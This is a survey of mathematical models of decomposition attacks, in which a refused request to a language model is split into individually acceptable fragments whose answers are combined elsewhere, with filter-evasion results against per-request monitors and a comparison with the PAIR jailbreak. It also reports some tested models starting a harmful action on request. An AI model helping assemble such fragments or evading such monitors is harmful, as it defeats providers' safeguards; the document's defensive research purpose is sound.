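# Mathematical models of how harmless answers from language models combine into harmful capability

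## How harmless answers can add up to a harmful result

Providers of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to prevent harmful use by training the models to refuse some requests and by filtering what users send and what the models return. Most services judge only the current request, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues note in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). A person whose request is refused can therefore split the task into smaller requests that each have ordinary uses, send them separately, and combine the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this a decomposition attack. Since 2023 they have developed mathematical models of when such an attack can succeed, how much each answer contributes to it, and what a provider can or cannot prevent.

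In these models, decomposition means splitting a task into several requests whose answers together complete it. Each request is a fragment, and the person or program that assembles the answers outside the service is the combiner.

### The definition

A decomposition attack meets two conditions: every request is acceptable together with its answer when judged alone, and the collection is not. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, express this with a pair of yes-or-no tests. One test looks at a single request x and its answer y, the other at the whole transcript. A harmful objective admits an attack of this kind if some transcript exists in which

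LocalBad(xₜ, yₜ) = 0 for every turn t, while Fail(whole transcript) = 1.

The argument requires that a transcript can be harmful even when every answer in it is harmless. Otherwise, a filter that caught every harmful answer would also catch every harmful transcript.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses a slightly different condition, that the requests together accomplish the harmful intent but none accomplishes it alone. A request can meet this condition and still be unacceptable. For example, asking where to buy stolen card numbers does not in itself accomplish the planned fraud, but a provider would still want to refuse. Sun and colleagues require each request to be both acceptable and insufficient for the harm on its own. This is the safer reading, since a request that a simple filter ought to reject poses no new problem.

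A lock with a three-digit binary code illustrates the definition. To a stranger, the eight possible codes, from 000 to 111, are equally likely. A service has the code and refuses to reveal it, but it will tell anyone any one digit, because single digits have some innocent use. One digit still leaves four possible codes, but a stranger who asks for each digit separately can open the lock, even though no single answer contained the code.

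### What a formal model has to specify

Sun and colleagues admit a protected task to their catalogue only if the service refuses a direct request for it and the attacker's own weaker model cannot complete it without the service. The weaker model must also be able to split the task into at least two requests, each of which a filter should allow when it sees only that request. The answers must be enough to complete the task only when combined. These rules exclude attacks that never needed the service and attacks that an ordinary filter could stop.

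A mathematical model must also describe how the answers are combined, because the finished product appears only at that step. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the combiner as a function C that turns k answers into one output, which counts as harmful if it falls in a forbidden set F. The function may stand for another language model or for a person who writes up the answers. The paper's harmless analogy is a robotics project whose builder asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions have little in common on the surface, and none of them reveals that the builder is making a robot.

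The blame the service deserves depends on what the attacker could already do. Someone who already knows two of the three digits of the lock code needs only one answer, and someone who knows all three needs none. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) represents this prior ability as probabilities. The attacker starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer to the forbidden question, and the service's replies shift those beliefs.

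Models also differ in what they count as harm, so they can judge the same case differently. Suppose an attacker holds two of the three digits. Sun and colleagues count success only when the attacker has received every required piece, so this attacker has not yet succeeded. Liao and colleagues measure the probability that the combined output is forbidden, which is one half if the combiner guesses the last digit. Glukhov and colleagues measure the change in the attacker's belief in the true code, which has risen from one eighth to one half. A rule that requires every piece is easy to check but ignores partial progress, which matters when the attacker can guess the rest or find it in a library.

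Finally, the provider has limited information. La Malfa and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the objective and the provider does not, so the same sequence of requests may come from a malicious user or an innocent one. They consider both stateless monitors, which judge each request on its own, and stateful monitors, which may also use the full history of earlier requests or a running summary of it. In the setting that Sun and colleagues study, the service may keep every request it has ever received and still not know which answers end up with the same person or group.

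### How decomposition differs from a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce a forbidden answer outright. Against the lock service, a jailbreak would trick the service into printing the whole code. Glukhov and colleagues call the person attempting this a security adversary. They score the attempt one if the output belongs to a set of impermissible outputs and zero if it doesn't, which anyone who knows the set can check. Their inferential adversary wants knowledge and may gain it without any output from that set.

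Escalation and decomposition attacks are easy to confuse because both can run over many turns. In an escalation attack such as Crescendo, the conversation starts innocently and drifts towards the forbidden content. La Malfa and colleagues point out that the fragments of a decomposition need not become more harmful as they go. An escalating conversation is meant to end in an answer that is itself forbidden, so a sufficiently good output filter could block it. The same filter would pass each of the three digits of the lock code, and a model that no one could jailbreak would still give them out.

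### Measuring what an answer reveals

Five quantities from probability and information theory recur in this literature. The lock is small enough to compute all of them by hand.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose the code is 101 and the attacker learns that the first digit is 1. The probability the attacker assigns to 101 rises from 1/8 to (1/8) / (1/2) = 1/4. The prior is the attacker's set of probabilities before questioning the service, and the posterior is the set afterwards.

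Entropy measures uncertainty over a whole set of possibilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With eight equally likely codes, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If one answer rules out four of them, 2 bits remain.

Mutual information is the average drop in entropy that an observation Y brings about:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

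Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Each of the code's three digits supplies 1 bit, and together they supply 3. The bits from separate answers do not always add up this way. Suppose the secret were instead whether the first two digits match. Either digit alone would supply 0 bits about the secret, because it leaves the odds exactly even. Both digits together would reveal the secret and supply 1 bit, which a provider would miss if it measured each answer separately.

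Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

If P is the posterior and Q is the prior, the first digit gives a divergence of 1 bit. Swapping the two makes the divergence infinite, because the prior gives positive probability to codes that have zero probability under the posterior. The divergence of the posterior from the prior, averaged over the possible answers, equals the mutual information. Liao and colleagues use the same formula to compare the answers a model gives with the answers its training data imply.

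Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1. After the first answer, the probability that the code begins with 1 rises from 1/2 to 1, and no other event's probability changes by more, so the distance is 1/2. TV is convenient for safety bounds because it caps the change in the probability of any forbidden outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, TV is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in natural logarithms, so a small divergence guarantees a small change in risk.

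| Digits known | Codes left | Probability of the true code | Entropy left (bits) | Divergence from prior (bits) | Total variation from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1/8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7/8 |

Measured in bits, each digit contributes equally. But the chance of opening the lock on the first try rises by 1/8, then 1/4, then 1/2, so the last digit adds four times as much as the first. Measured by total variation, the order is reversed, and the first digit contributes the most. There is therefore no single correct way to measure how much a fragment contributed, and each leakage score that researchers have proposed for language models depends on a choice of measure.

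### From classified databases to mosaic prompts

Computer scientists encountered this problem in databases with secret information long before language models existed. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes a user who knows the facts in a set called KNOWN and must not learn any in a set called UNKNOWN. Each query adds to KNOWN, and security fails once the two sets overlap.

*Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) discusses the aggregation problem, in which a collection of data needs more protection than its individual elements do. In one example, a company's list of employees and its list of projects are each only confidential, but the fact that a cartographer, a driver and an explosives expert all work on a project called Special-Deliveries is secret. In another, a single entry in a well-known agency's telephone book can have a lower classification than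 the whole book. The paper also defines a measure of inference, the share of the original entropy that a disclosure removes, by which revealing one digit of the lock code would score one third. A disclosure that scores above a set threshold counts as a leak.

American law on official secrets includes a rule close to the definition of decomposition. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association that meets the ordinary standard for secrecy and that the individual items do not reveal.

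Database designers had remedies that do not carry over well to language models. If the link between flights and their cargo is sensitive, Denning and colleagues can store that link in a separate table and classify the table. A language model has no such table. Even in databases, the telephone book problem was hard to solve. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide from the US National Computer Security Center, found no effective mechanism for limiting how many similar records a person may collect, and reported that some researchers thought such limits unsound in principle. They also asked whether the telephone book rule was meant to protect the size of the staff, the identity of certain employees, or something else. Without an answer, nobody can say how many entries are too many. Providers of language models face the same difficulty whenever they forbid a topic without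 saying which piece of knowledge about it is dangerous.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, brought the idea to language models under the name "mosaic prompts". They write a forbidden text w as

w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}),

where the e's are permitted expressions and S is the structure that joins them. The user obtains each expression in a separate conversation and supplies S from their own knowledge. Their illustration is malicious software assembled from functions that are individually benign. The filter may judge every expression correctly and still fail, because neither the other expressions nor the structure ever pass through it. A footnote credits Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole, in which several robots each perform an innocent-looking act and a human being is poisoned.

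In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues (2023) consider, a filter allows only two different outputs. A user could still recover any forbidden text one bit at a time by having one output stand for 0 and the other for 1. This assumes that the model follows encoding instructions faithfully and that the provider does little to restrict inputs. The case shows that filtering outputs alone cannot guarantee that forbidden text stays hidden, but it is little evidence of how often such attacks work. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that a user who assembles a text from permitted pieces has to know which pieces to ask for. A model that will output any letter of the alphabet has not disclosed a secret document, since only someone who already has the document knows which letters to request.

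Later models address three questions. The first is whether the parts can combine at all, which is a yes-or-no question of logic. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. The second is how much the parts reveal, which is a matter of degree and has an answer even for an attacker who stops at two of the lock's three digits. The third is whether anyone can detect the attack, which depends on the provider's records. If three accounts each request a different digit, the log looks the same whether the accounts belong to three strangers with one digit each or to one person who now has all three and can open the lock.

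## Capabilities as sets, and rules for combining them

The simplest formal models of decomposition use logic. They specify what a person has and the rules for combining those things, which together determine whether anything forbidden follows. Cosimo Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* presents a model of this type for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model calls software tools. Its capabilities are therefore abilities such as searching for flights or querying a database. The mathematics works equally well if a capability is a piece of information that an attacker has obtained from a chat assistant.

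Spera works at Minerva CQ, a company in California, and has a commercial interest in the approach. The paper discloses a provisional patent on using this approach to verify safety.

### Capabilities and rules

A capability hypergraph consists of a finite set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of results T. The rule fires only when every capability in S is present, and firing adds every capability in T. In the paper's running example, a travel assistant can book a flight only after it has both optimised the price and checked the visa requirements. A hypergraph can represent the requirement that both conditions hold because it links groups of points to other groups, whereas an ordinary graph links points only two at a time.

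The lock with the three-digit code needs five capabilities: knowing each digit (d₁, d₂ and d₃), knowing the whole code, and opening the lock. Two rules connect them:

{d₁, d₂, d₃} → {code}

{code} → {open}

Suppose that opening the lock is the only forbidden capability.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything that someone who holds A can reach by applying the rules. To compute it, begin with C₀ = A and at each step add the results of every rule whose preconditions are already present:

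Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {results T of every rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}.

The process ends when a step adds nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Spera's algorithm does this without rechecking every rule at every step. It keeps a list of capabilities still to process and, for each rule, a count of the preconditions not yet met. Processing a capability lowers the count of every rule that needs it. When a count reaches zero, the rule fires, and the algorithm adds any new capabilities it produces to the list. For an attacker who holds all three digits, the algorithm runs as follows.

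| Capability processed | Unmet conditions for "code" | Unmet conditions for "open" | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 3 | 1 | d₁, d₂, d₃ |
| d₁ | 2 | 1 | d₁, d₂, d₃ |
| d₂ | 1 | 1 | d₁, d₂, d₃ |
| d₃ | 0 (rule fires) | 1 | d₁, d₂, d₃, code |
| code | 0 | 0 (rule fires) | d₁, d₂, d₃, code, open |
| open | 0 | 0 | no change; the list is empty |

If an attacker starts with only d₁ and d₂, the count stops at one and the list empties. The closure is {d₁, d₂}, so the set is safe.

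The algorithm is fast because each capability enters the list at most once, and a rule's count falls at most once for each of its preconditions. With n capabilities and m rules, each with at most k preconditions, the running time is at worst proportional to n + mk. Once someone has written the rules down, a computer can check a system with thousands of them almost instantly.

### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

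Spera's central theorem needs only three capabilities. Call them u₁, u₂ and f, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₁.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

So the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. A provider that checks each tool, each answer or each customer separately may correctly approve each one and still allow the forbidden result.

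Rules with more preconditions create more of these pairs. Spera (2026), in *Safety as Computation*, a follow-up about customer-service dialogues, puts the minimum at 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 for a rule with k preconditions that leads to something forbidden. This is the number of ways to divide the preconditions between two holders so that neither holder has them all. The lock has three such divisions, each with one digit on one side and two on the other. A rule with ten preconditions has 511. (The count assumes that no smaller part of the preconditions is already enough.)

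A graph of pairwise links cannot reproduce the theorem. In such a graph, a link from u to v means that u alone is enough to obtain v. Anything reachable from a combined set is then reachable from a single member of it, so

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B).

In a graph, if neither A nor B reaches f, their union does not reach it either. A graph therefore cannot correctly represent the three-capability example. Drawing links from u₁ and u₂ to f would make each holder look dangerous alone, while omitting the links would make the pair look harmless. Adding a point labelled "u₁ and u₂ together" does not help, because some link would have to lead to it from u₁ alone or from u₂ alone.

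The theorem builds on older ideas. Spera acknowledges that the closure is a standard form of inference in logic, and calls Petri nets, a type of diagram from the 1960s for processes that run side by side, a closely related formalism. The paper claims the first formal proof only "in the capability-composition setting". *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar, older result from computer security. McCullough found that connecting two systems can destroy non-interference, the guarantee that secret activity has no effect on what outsiders observe.

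*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models AI agents with divided permissions, points out that a group can reach exactly what one agent with all the group's permissions could reach, so splitting capabilities among several holders creates no new power. The failure comes from reviewing each agent alone instead of the whole population. A reviewer who clears a customer holding two digits assumes that the customer will never meet the holder of the third. The paper traces the problem to 1976, when access-control researchers asked whether a system's rules could ever let someone acquire a right they should not have.

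### The boundary between safe and unsafe

Adding capabilities never shrinks a closure. If B is a subset of A, every rule that applies to B also applies to A, so cl(B) lies inside cl(A). So every subset of a safe set is safe or, equivalently, every set containing an unsafe set is unsafe.

This makes the boundary easy to describe. Take any unsafe set and remove capabilities one at a time, keeping each removal if the remainder is still unsafe. The process ends with a minimal unsafe set, from which nothing more can go without making it safe. Every unsafe set contains at least one of these, so a complete list of them settles every case. The lock has one minimal unsafe set of digits, {d₁, d₂, d₃}. (Strictly, {code} and {open} are minimal unsafe sets as well, but the service does not hand those out.)

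Spera uses the list of minimal unsafe sets to judge groups of agents. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain at least one of these sets. A single yes-or-no check doesn't require the list, because running the closure algorithm on the combined capabilities gives the same answer. The list is more useful to a provider deciding which capabilities to withhold.

### What a provider has to block

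To make every remaining combination safe, a provider must withhold at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. Mathematicians call the withheld members a hitting set, or transversal. Withholding them is enough because every unsafe combination contains a minimal unsafe set, and the provider has withheld at least one member of each.

If an attacker needs all three digits, withholding any one of them is enough to stop the attack. The provider can withhold the digit with the fewest innocent uses and keep giving out the other two.

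Now suppose the locksmith uses only codes with an even number of ones, such as 101. Any two digits then determine the third, which adds three rules:

{d₁, d₂} → {d₃}, {d₁, d₃} → {d₂}, {d₂, d₃} → {d₁}.

The minimal unsafe sets are now {d₁, d₂}, {d₁, d₃} and {d₂, d₃}. Withholding d₁ leaves {d₂, d₃} available, so the provider has to withhold two digits. In general, if any t of n fragments are enough, the provider must withhold n − t + 1 of them, which is seven when any four of ten suffice. Redundancy therefore increases how much information ordinary users lose. This count assumes that the provider decides in advance what to withhold from everyone. The loss to users is different if a monitor decides as requests arrive from separate accounts.

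Blocking a few sources can sometimes disable a long list of minimal unsafe sets. For example, a product might have twenty necessary parts, each available from either of two sources. The model needs 41 rules, one for each source and one to join the parts. An attacker can choose sources in 2²⁰ ways, so there are 1,048,576 minimal unsafe sets. Blocking both sources of any one part disables all of them.

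### How hard the boundary is to compute

*Safety is Non-Compositional* states that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has a fast algorithm for any of them.

The claim is wrong unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The definition of a minimal unsafe set gives a fast test. The closure algorithm must reach something forbidden when run on the whole set, but must reach nothing forbidden when run with any one member left out. A set with b members takes b + 1 runs, or four for the lock. The paper's proof reduces from testing whether a given collection is a minimal hitting set, which is easy for the same reason.

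A provider might also ask whether a fragment is essential to any attack, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal unsafe set, but this is hard to decide. Logicians studied the equivalent problem as a form of abduction, the search for assumptions that would explain an observation. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) reports that, for rules of the kind Spera uses, finding one minimal explanation is easy, but deciding whether a given assumption occurs in any minimal explanation is NP-complete. The same contrast appears in database theory, where a key is a minimal set of columns that determines all the others in a table. *Monadic Datalog over Finite Structures with Bounded Treewidth* (2008) notes that testing whether a column belongs to any key is NP-complete. So a provider can quickly confirm that a suspected combination is dangerous and contains no unnecessary fragments, but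 may have no quick way to confirm that a fragment is irrelevant to every dangerous combination.

Producing the full list is also hard, partly because it can be so long, so researchers measure the running time against the combined length of the input and the output. If attackers can start only from what a service provides, Spera's construction shows that listing the minimal unsafe sets is at least as hard as listing minimal hitting sets. *Enumeration of minimal transversals of hypergraphs of bounded VC-dimension* (2024) describes the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm for listing minimal hitting sets as a long-standing open question, and gives fast algorithms for several restricted families. *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (2026) has since shown that the time must grow faster than any polynomial, assuming that satisfiability, a standard hard problem in logic,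 takes exponential time. These results apply when the provider already has the rules. If it must discover harmful combinations by testing them, it can need exponentially many queries.

Another of Spera's theorems fails on the paper's own example. It states that capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding one to a small set enlarges the closure at least as much as adding it to a larger set. Spera uses this to guarantee that always picking the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible gain. But adding u₂ to the empty set enlarges the closure by one capability, while adding it to {u₁} enlarges the closure by two, u₂ and f. Joint preconditions produce increasing returns, so a search based only on immediate gains can miss fragments that seem useless until they are combined with others.

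### The same model in database language

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that the model is equivalent to a small part of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied for decades. Each capability v becomes a statement has(v), and each rule becomes an implication. The lock's main rule, for example, becomes

has(d₁) ∧ has(d₂) ∧ has(d₃) ⇒ has(code).

The translation works in both directions. The closure corresponds to the set of statements that a Datalog program can derive, and the minimal unsafe sets correspond to the smallest sets of starting facts from which it derives something forbidden. In Datalog terms, the theorem about unions means only that two databases may each lack a fact that some rule needs, and that merging them can supply it. Spera accepts that the link between such rules and logic is classical, and presents the exact equivalence and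 its consequences as the contribution.

A practical benefit is that database researchers have methods for tracking which original facts led to each conclusion. In the lock example, these methods would produce a certificate naming the three digits that opened it, and an auditor could check the certificate by applying the rules again. When a single rule changes, Datalog systems can also update their conclusions without starting over, which helps if an organisation often adds tools.

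The equivalence also shows that the model cannot express a capability that reduces danger, because its rules can only add capabilities. Suppose a chemist may use certain equipment only while a supervisor is present. In reality the supervisor reduces the danger, but in the model a chemist with a supervisor can do everything that a chemist alone can do. Spera lists revocable capabilities, uncertain rules and capabilities whose meaning depends on context among the cases the equivalence does not cover.

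### How common joint dependencies are

The theorem shows that harmful combinations are possible, but not how often they occur. To test whether joint preconditions matter in practice, Spera examined 900 trajectories from two public benchmarks. Each trajectory records the steps needed to complete a task with several tools. In 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step needed two or more earlier results together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

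These figures measure dependencies, not harm. A trip that needs both a price and a visa check counts the same as a dangerous combination would. Spera also reports how often different planning methods started a step before all its preconditions were ready. On tasks whose branches finished at different times, a fixed sequence of steps started too early in 38.2% of the cases with joint dependencies, and a planner based on pairwise links did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did, but it was built to follow the rules, so this result only confirms that the software worked. Spera says the study does not show that any safety incident occurred in a deployed system.

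The study has other weaknesses. An automatic rule identified the dependencies, and annotators checked only a tenth of the sample. Replications on two more datasets, with labels from independent sources, were still pending. The Datalog paper reports the same percentages but attributes them to sessions in a telecoms company's system with twelve capabilities, and it describes each planning error as two safe sets that jointly reached something forbidden. Neither detail appears in the original study, so its own description is safer to rely on. If the result holds up, it suggests that joint dependencies are too common in innocent work to be a useful warning sign.

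Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring danger. They studied skills from a public registry called ClawHub, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. They labeled each skill with some of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden patterns. Of 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern on their own. These 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, 22.25% of which matched a forbidden pattern when the two skills were taken together.

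Most of the matches were false alarms. Two language models and then a person checked a sample of 200. After weighting the patterns by frequency, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval: 11.3% to 27.4%). That still implies about 14,000 risky matches in one registry, and a scanner that inspects skills individually could find none of them.

Models do not always act on such a combination. When directly asked to take a harmful action that one set of pairs made possible, Claude Haiku 4.5 began it in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped partway, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment that kept the request fixed, compliance was highest with no skills installed. The installed skills determine which actions are possible, but they did not cause the models to comply.

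Failures that need three components appear to be rarer. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examined updates to the software that surrounds an agent's language model. On one benchmark, 3 of 578 eligible triples of updates (0.52%) failed only when all three were present. The low rate offers little reassurance about decomposition attacks, because an attacker looks for combinations that work rather than choosing at random.

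### When the order of steps matters

A closure depends only on which capabilities are present. When an agent carries out a task, whether harm occurs can also depend on the order of the steps. For example, encrypting a confidential file before sending it is safe, but sending it before encrypting it is not, even though both sequences use the same two capabilities.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, represent what a skill can do as every ordered arrangement of one or more of its capabilities. A skill with capabilities a and b has four arrangements: a, b, ab and ba. Two such skills with no capabilities in common have eight arrangements between them. Their combination has four capabilities and 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 arrangements, of which 56 are new.

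Zhou and colleagues prove three results from this definition. First, if a combination is safe, each of its skills is safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination. Second, when two safe skills do so, every unsafe arrangement is one that only the combination makes possible. Third, a reviewer who examines each skill separately cannot observe those unsafe arrangements. The proofs need little more than the definitions, since removing what the skills can do separately leaves only what they can do together. The definition counts every possible ordering, even those in which one step produces nothing the next can use.

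*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) adds probability. It represents skills as points in a network whose links depend on the task, and a possible course of action as a path through them. The risk of a path is the probability that the agent takes it multiplied by the probability that it then leads to harm. If an agent takes a path in 20% of cases and half of those lead to harm, the risk is 10%. A dangerous path that the agent almost never takes may therefore matter less than a moderately risky one that it takes often, whereas the closure treats both as reachable.

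These refinements matter most when nobody is steering the agent. In a decomposition attack, a person chooses the fragments and the order in which to use them, so it is enough to ask whether some order could work. For example, the lock's three digits are equally useful whichever one the person learns first.

### What the basic model assumes

The closure is only as complete as the list of rules. If no rule records that the lock's digits follow a pattern, the model will wrongly classify two digits as safe. Writing rules also takes work. In tests of *ToolGuardian* (2026), a rule-based checker for agents' tool calls, running the rules added almost no overhead compared with the other stages. Designing the vocabulary, writing the policies and exceptions, and validating the resulting decisions took more effort.

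Rules can also come from data, though this loses some information. In *Safety as Computation*, Spera extracted 34 rules from a collection of booking dialogues, keeping a rule if the result followed its preconditions within three turns at least 75% of the time. The model then treats the kept rules as certain and ignores the rest. It would therefore leave out a combination that produces something dangerous in half of all attempts, though this simplification may be reasonable for hotel bookings. Harmful combinations are also likely to be rare in records of ordinary use, so the method would have few examples to learn from.

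Spera assumes that capabilities never expire within the period under study. This is often realistic for an attacker who saves every answer, but some information goes out of date. If the lock's code changed every night, three digits collected on three different days would be useless together, but the closure would still include the ability to open the lock.

The basic version has no probabilities either. Spera leaves them as an extension and notes that they are manageable when rules fire independently and share no earlier steps, but harder otherwise. The model can record how many capabilities an attacker still lacks, which Spera calls the acquisition distance. For the lock, it falls from three to two to one as the attacker learns digits. This number doesn't measure how easily the attacker could guess what is missing. Someone with two digits has an even chance of opening the lock on the first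 try, but the model classifies that person as safe, just as it does someone with none.

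## Measuring leakage as a change in the attacker's beliefs

Unlike the closure, probabilities can express partial progress, such as knowing two of the lock's three digits. Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage by how much the service's replies strengthen an attacker's belief in an answer the attacker should not learn.

### The inferential adversary

An inferential adversary starts with a forbidden question q and a prior p(a | q) over its possible answers a. They send k requests to the service and keep a record h of the requests and replies. The record turns the prior into a posterior, p(a | h, q). The provider's concern is a set A of forbidden answers, and the attacker chooses requests that maximise

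s(q, h) = Σ p(a | h, q) log [p(a | h, q) / p(a | q)], summed over the answers a in A.

The formula measures only how much the replies change the attacker's beliefs, not whether the replies look harmful. A textbook fact can therefore raise the score, and a reply that any filter would block scores zero if the attacker already knew its content.

The sum also excludes answers that are not forbidden. Suppose the lock's code is 101 and the service convinces a stranger that it is 000. The stranger's beliefs have changed by 3 bits, which would count as leakage under a limit on ordinary mutual information. But the stranger still cannot open the lock, so the score for the true code does not rise.

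When only one answer is forbidden, the sum has a single term:

leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)].

Glukhov and colleagues call this quantity impermissible information leakage.

### Why the score has this form

A simpler measure would be accuracy, meaning whether the attacker's best guess is right before and after the attack. But accuracy doesn't reflect changes in confidence. If the right answer was already the attacker's best guess and their belief in it rises from 40% to 95%, accuracy stays the same.

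The usual remedy is to charge the attacker −log p for the probability p they give to the right answer, which is called the cross-entropy. The drop in this charge is

log p(after) − log p(before) = log [p(after) / p(before)].

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider had already used this log ratio in *Belief in Information Flow* to measure how much a computer program reveals about secret data. They proved that its values for successive observations can be added to get the total, which makes it convenient for measuring how much many answers reveal together.

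Glukhov and colleagues rejected this measure because it depends only on the ratio of the attacker's final belief to the initial one. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 both come to about 3.17 bits, although the first attacker ends up nearly certain of the answer and the second still gives it less than a 1% chance. Multiplying each result by the final belief gives 2.85 bits for the first attacker and 0.03 for the second.

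The product is also one term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. After one digit of the lock code, four codes remain, and each contributes 0.25 bits to the total divergence of 1 bit. The leakage score keeps only the true code's contribution. The argument for this formula would also support others, since multiplying by the square of the final belief would separate the two attackers as well.

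Because of this weighting, an attack that misleads as often as it informs can still show substantial leakage when researchers average over many questions. Suppose the replies raise an attacker's belief in the truth from 0.1 to 0.9 on one question and lower it from 0.9 to 0.1 on another. The log ratios cancel, but the weighted scores are +2.85 and −0.32 bits, which average 1.27 bits.

### What the last fragment contributes

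For the lock, the two measures give very different accounts of the same three answers.

| Digits known | Belief in the true code | Log ratio (bits) | Leakage score (bits) | Added to the score by this digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The last digit the attacker learns adds two of the three bits, eight times as much as the first, regardless of the order in which the attacker asks for them. A provider therefore cannot find the dangerous fragment by inspecting fragments individually. Tested alone, each digit scores 0.25 bits, and the three results sum to 0.75 bits, a quarter of the true total.

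Measuring each answer against the attacker's belief just before it arrives does not recover the total either, because the three steps score 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.75. The log ratios do add up, giving 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Weighting makes the score sensitive to certainty, but it also means the scores for successive answers can't simply be added, so limits on leakage over many answers need a separate argument.

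Withholding any one digit keeps the score at 1 instead of 3. A monitor that tracks earlier requests could do this by refusing only the third request, and most users would be unaffected.

### The multiple-choice experiment

Glukhov and colleagues tested their approach on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a collection of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and experts did not consider them explicitly dangerous. The researchers kept only the questions that at least one of two filter models flagged as unsafe: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity.

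A small attacking model first answered each question alone, and the probabilities it gave to the answer options served as the prior. It then asked a larger model up to six narrower questions, kept the relevant parts of the replies, and answered the original question again. Its new probabilities were the posterior. The researchers left out questions on which the attacking model was already about 97% sure of one option.

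The attacking models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Two of the four answering models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had ordinary safety training. The others were DeRTa, which had extra training in refusal, and a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to forget hazardous material. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the effect sizes may be out of date. Filters screened both requests and replies, and the attacker received nothing if either triggered a filter.

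The comparison was PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting a prompt until the larger model answers the forbidden question directly. PAIR was also limited to six interactions. On average, decomposition leaked more than PAIR, triggered the filters less often and took less time. It also changed wrong answers into right ones more often.

The published paper shows average leakage only in charts. An October 2024 preprint by Glukhov and colleagues includes a table of results from an earlier setup, which used biology and chemistry questions and one filter model. The table gives average leakage with its standard error, and the average number of times the filter flagged each attack.

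| Method | Attacking model | Biology leakage | Chemistry leakage | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

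Three of the four differences in leakage between the methods were statistically significant. The exception was chemistry with Mistral 7B (p = 0.317). The definition does not specify the base of the logarithm, so the averages are more useful for comparing attacks than for recovering the probabilities.

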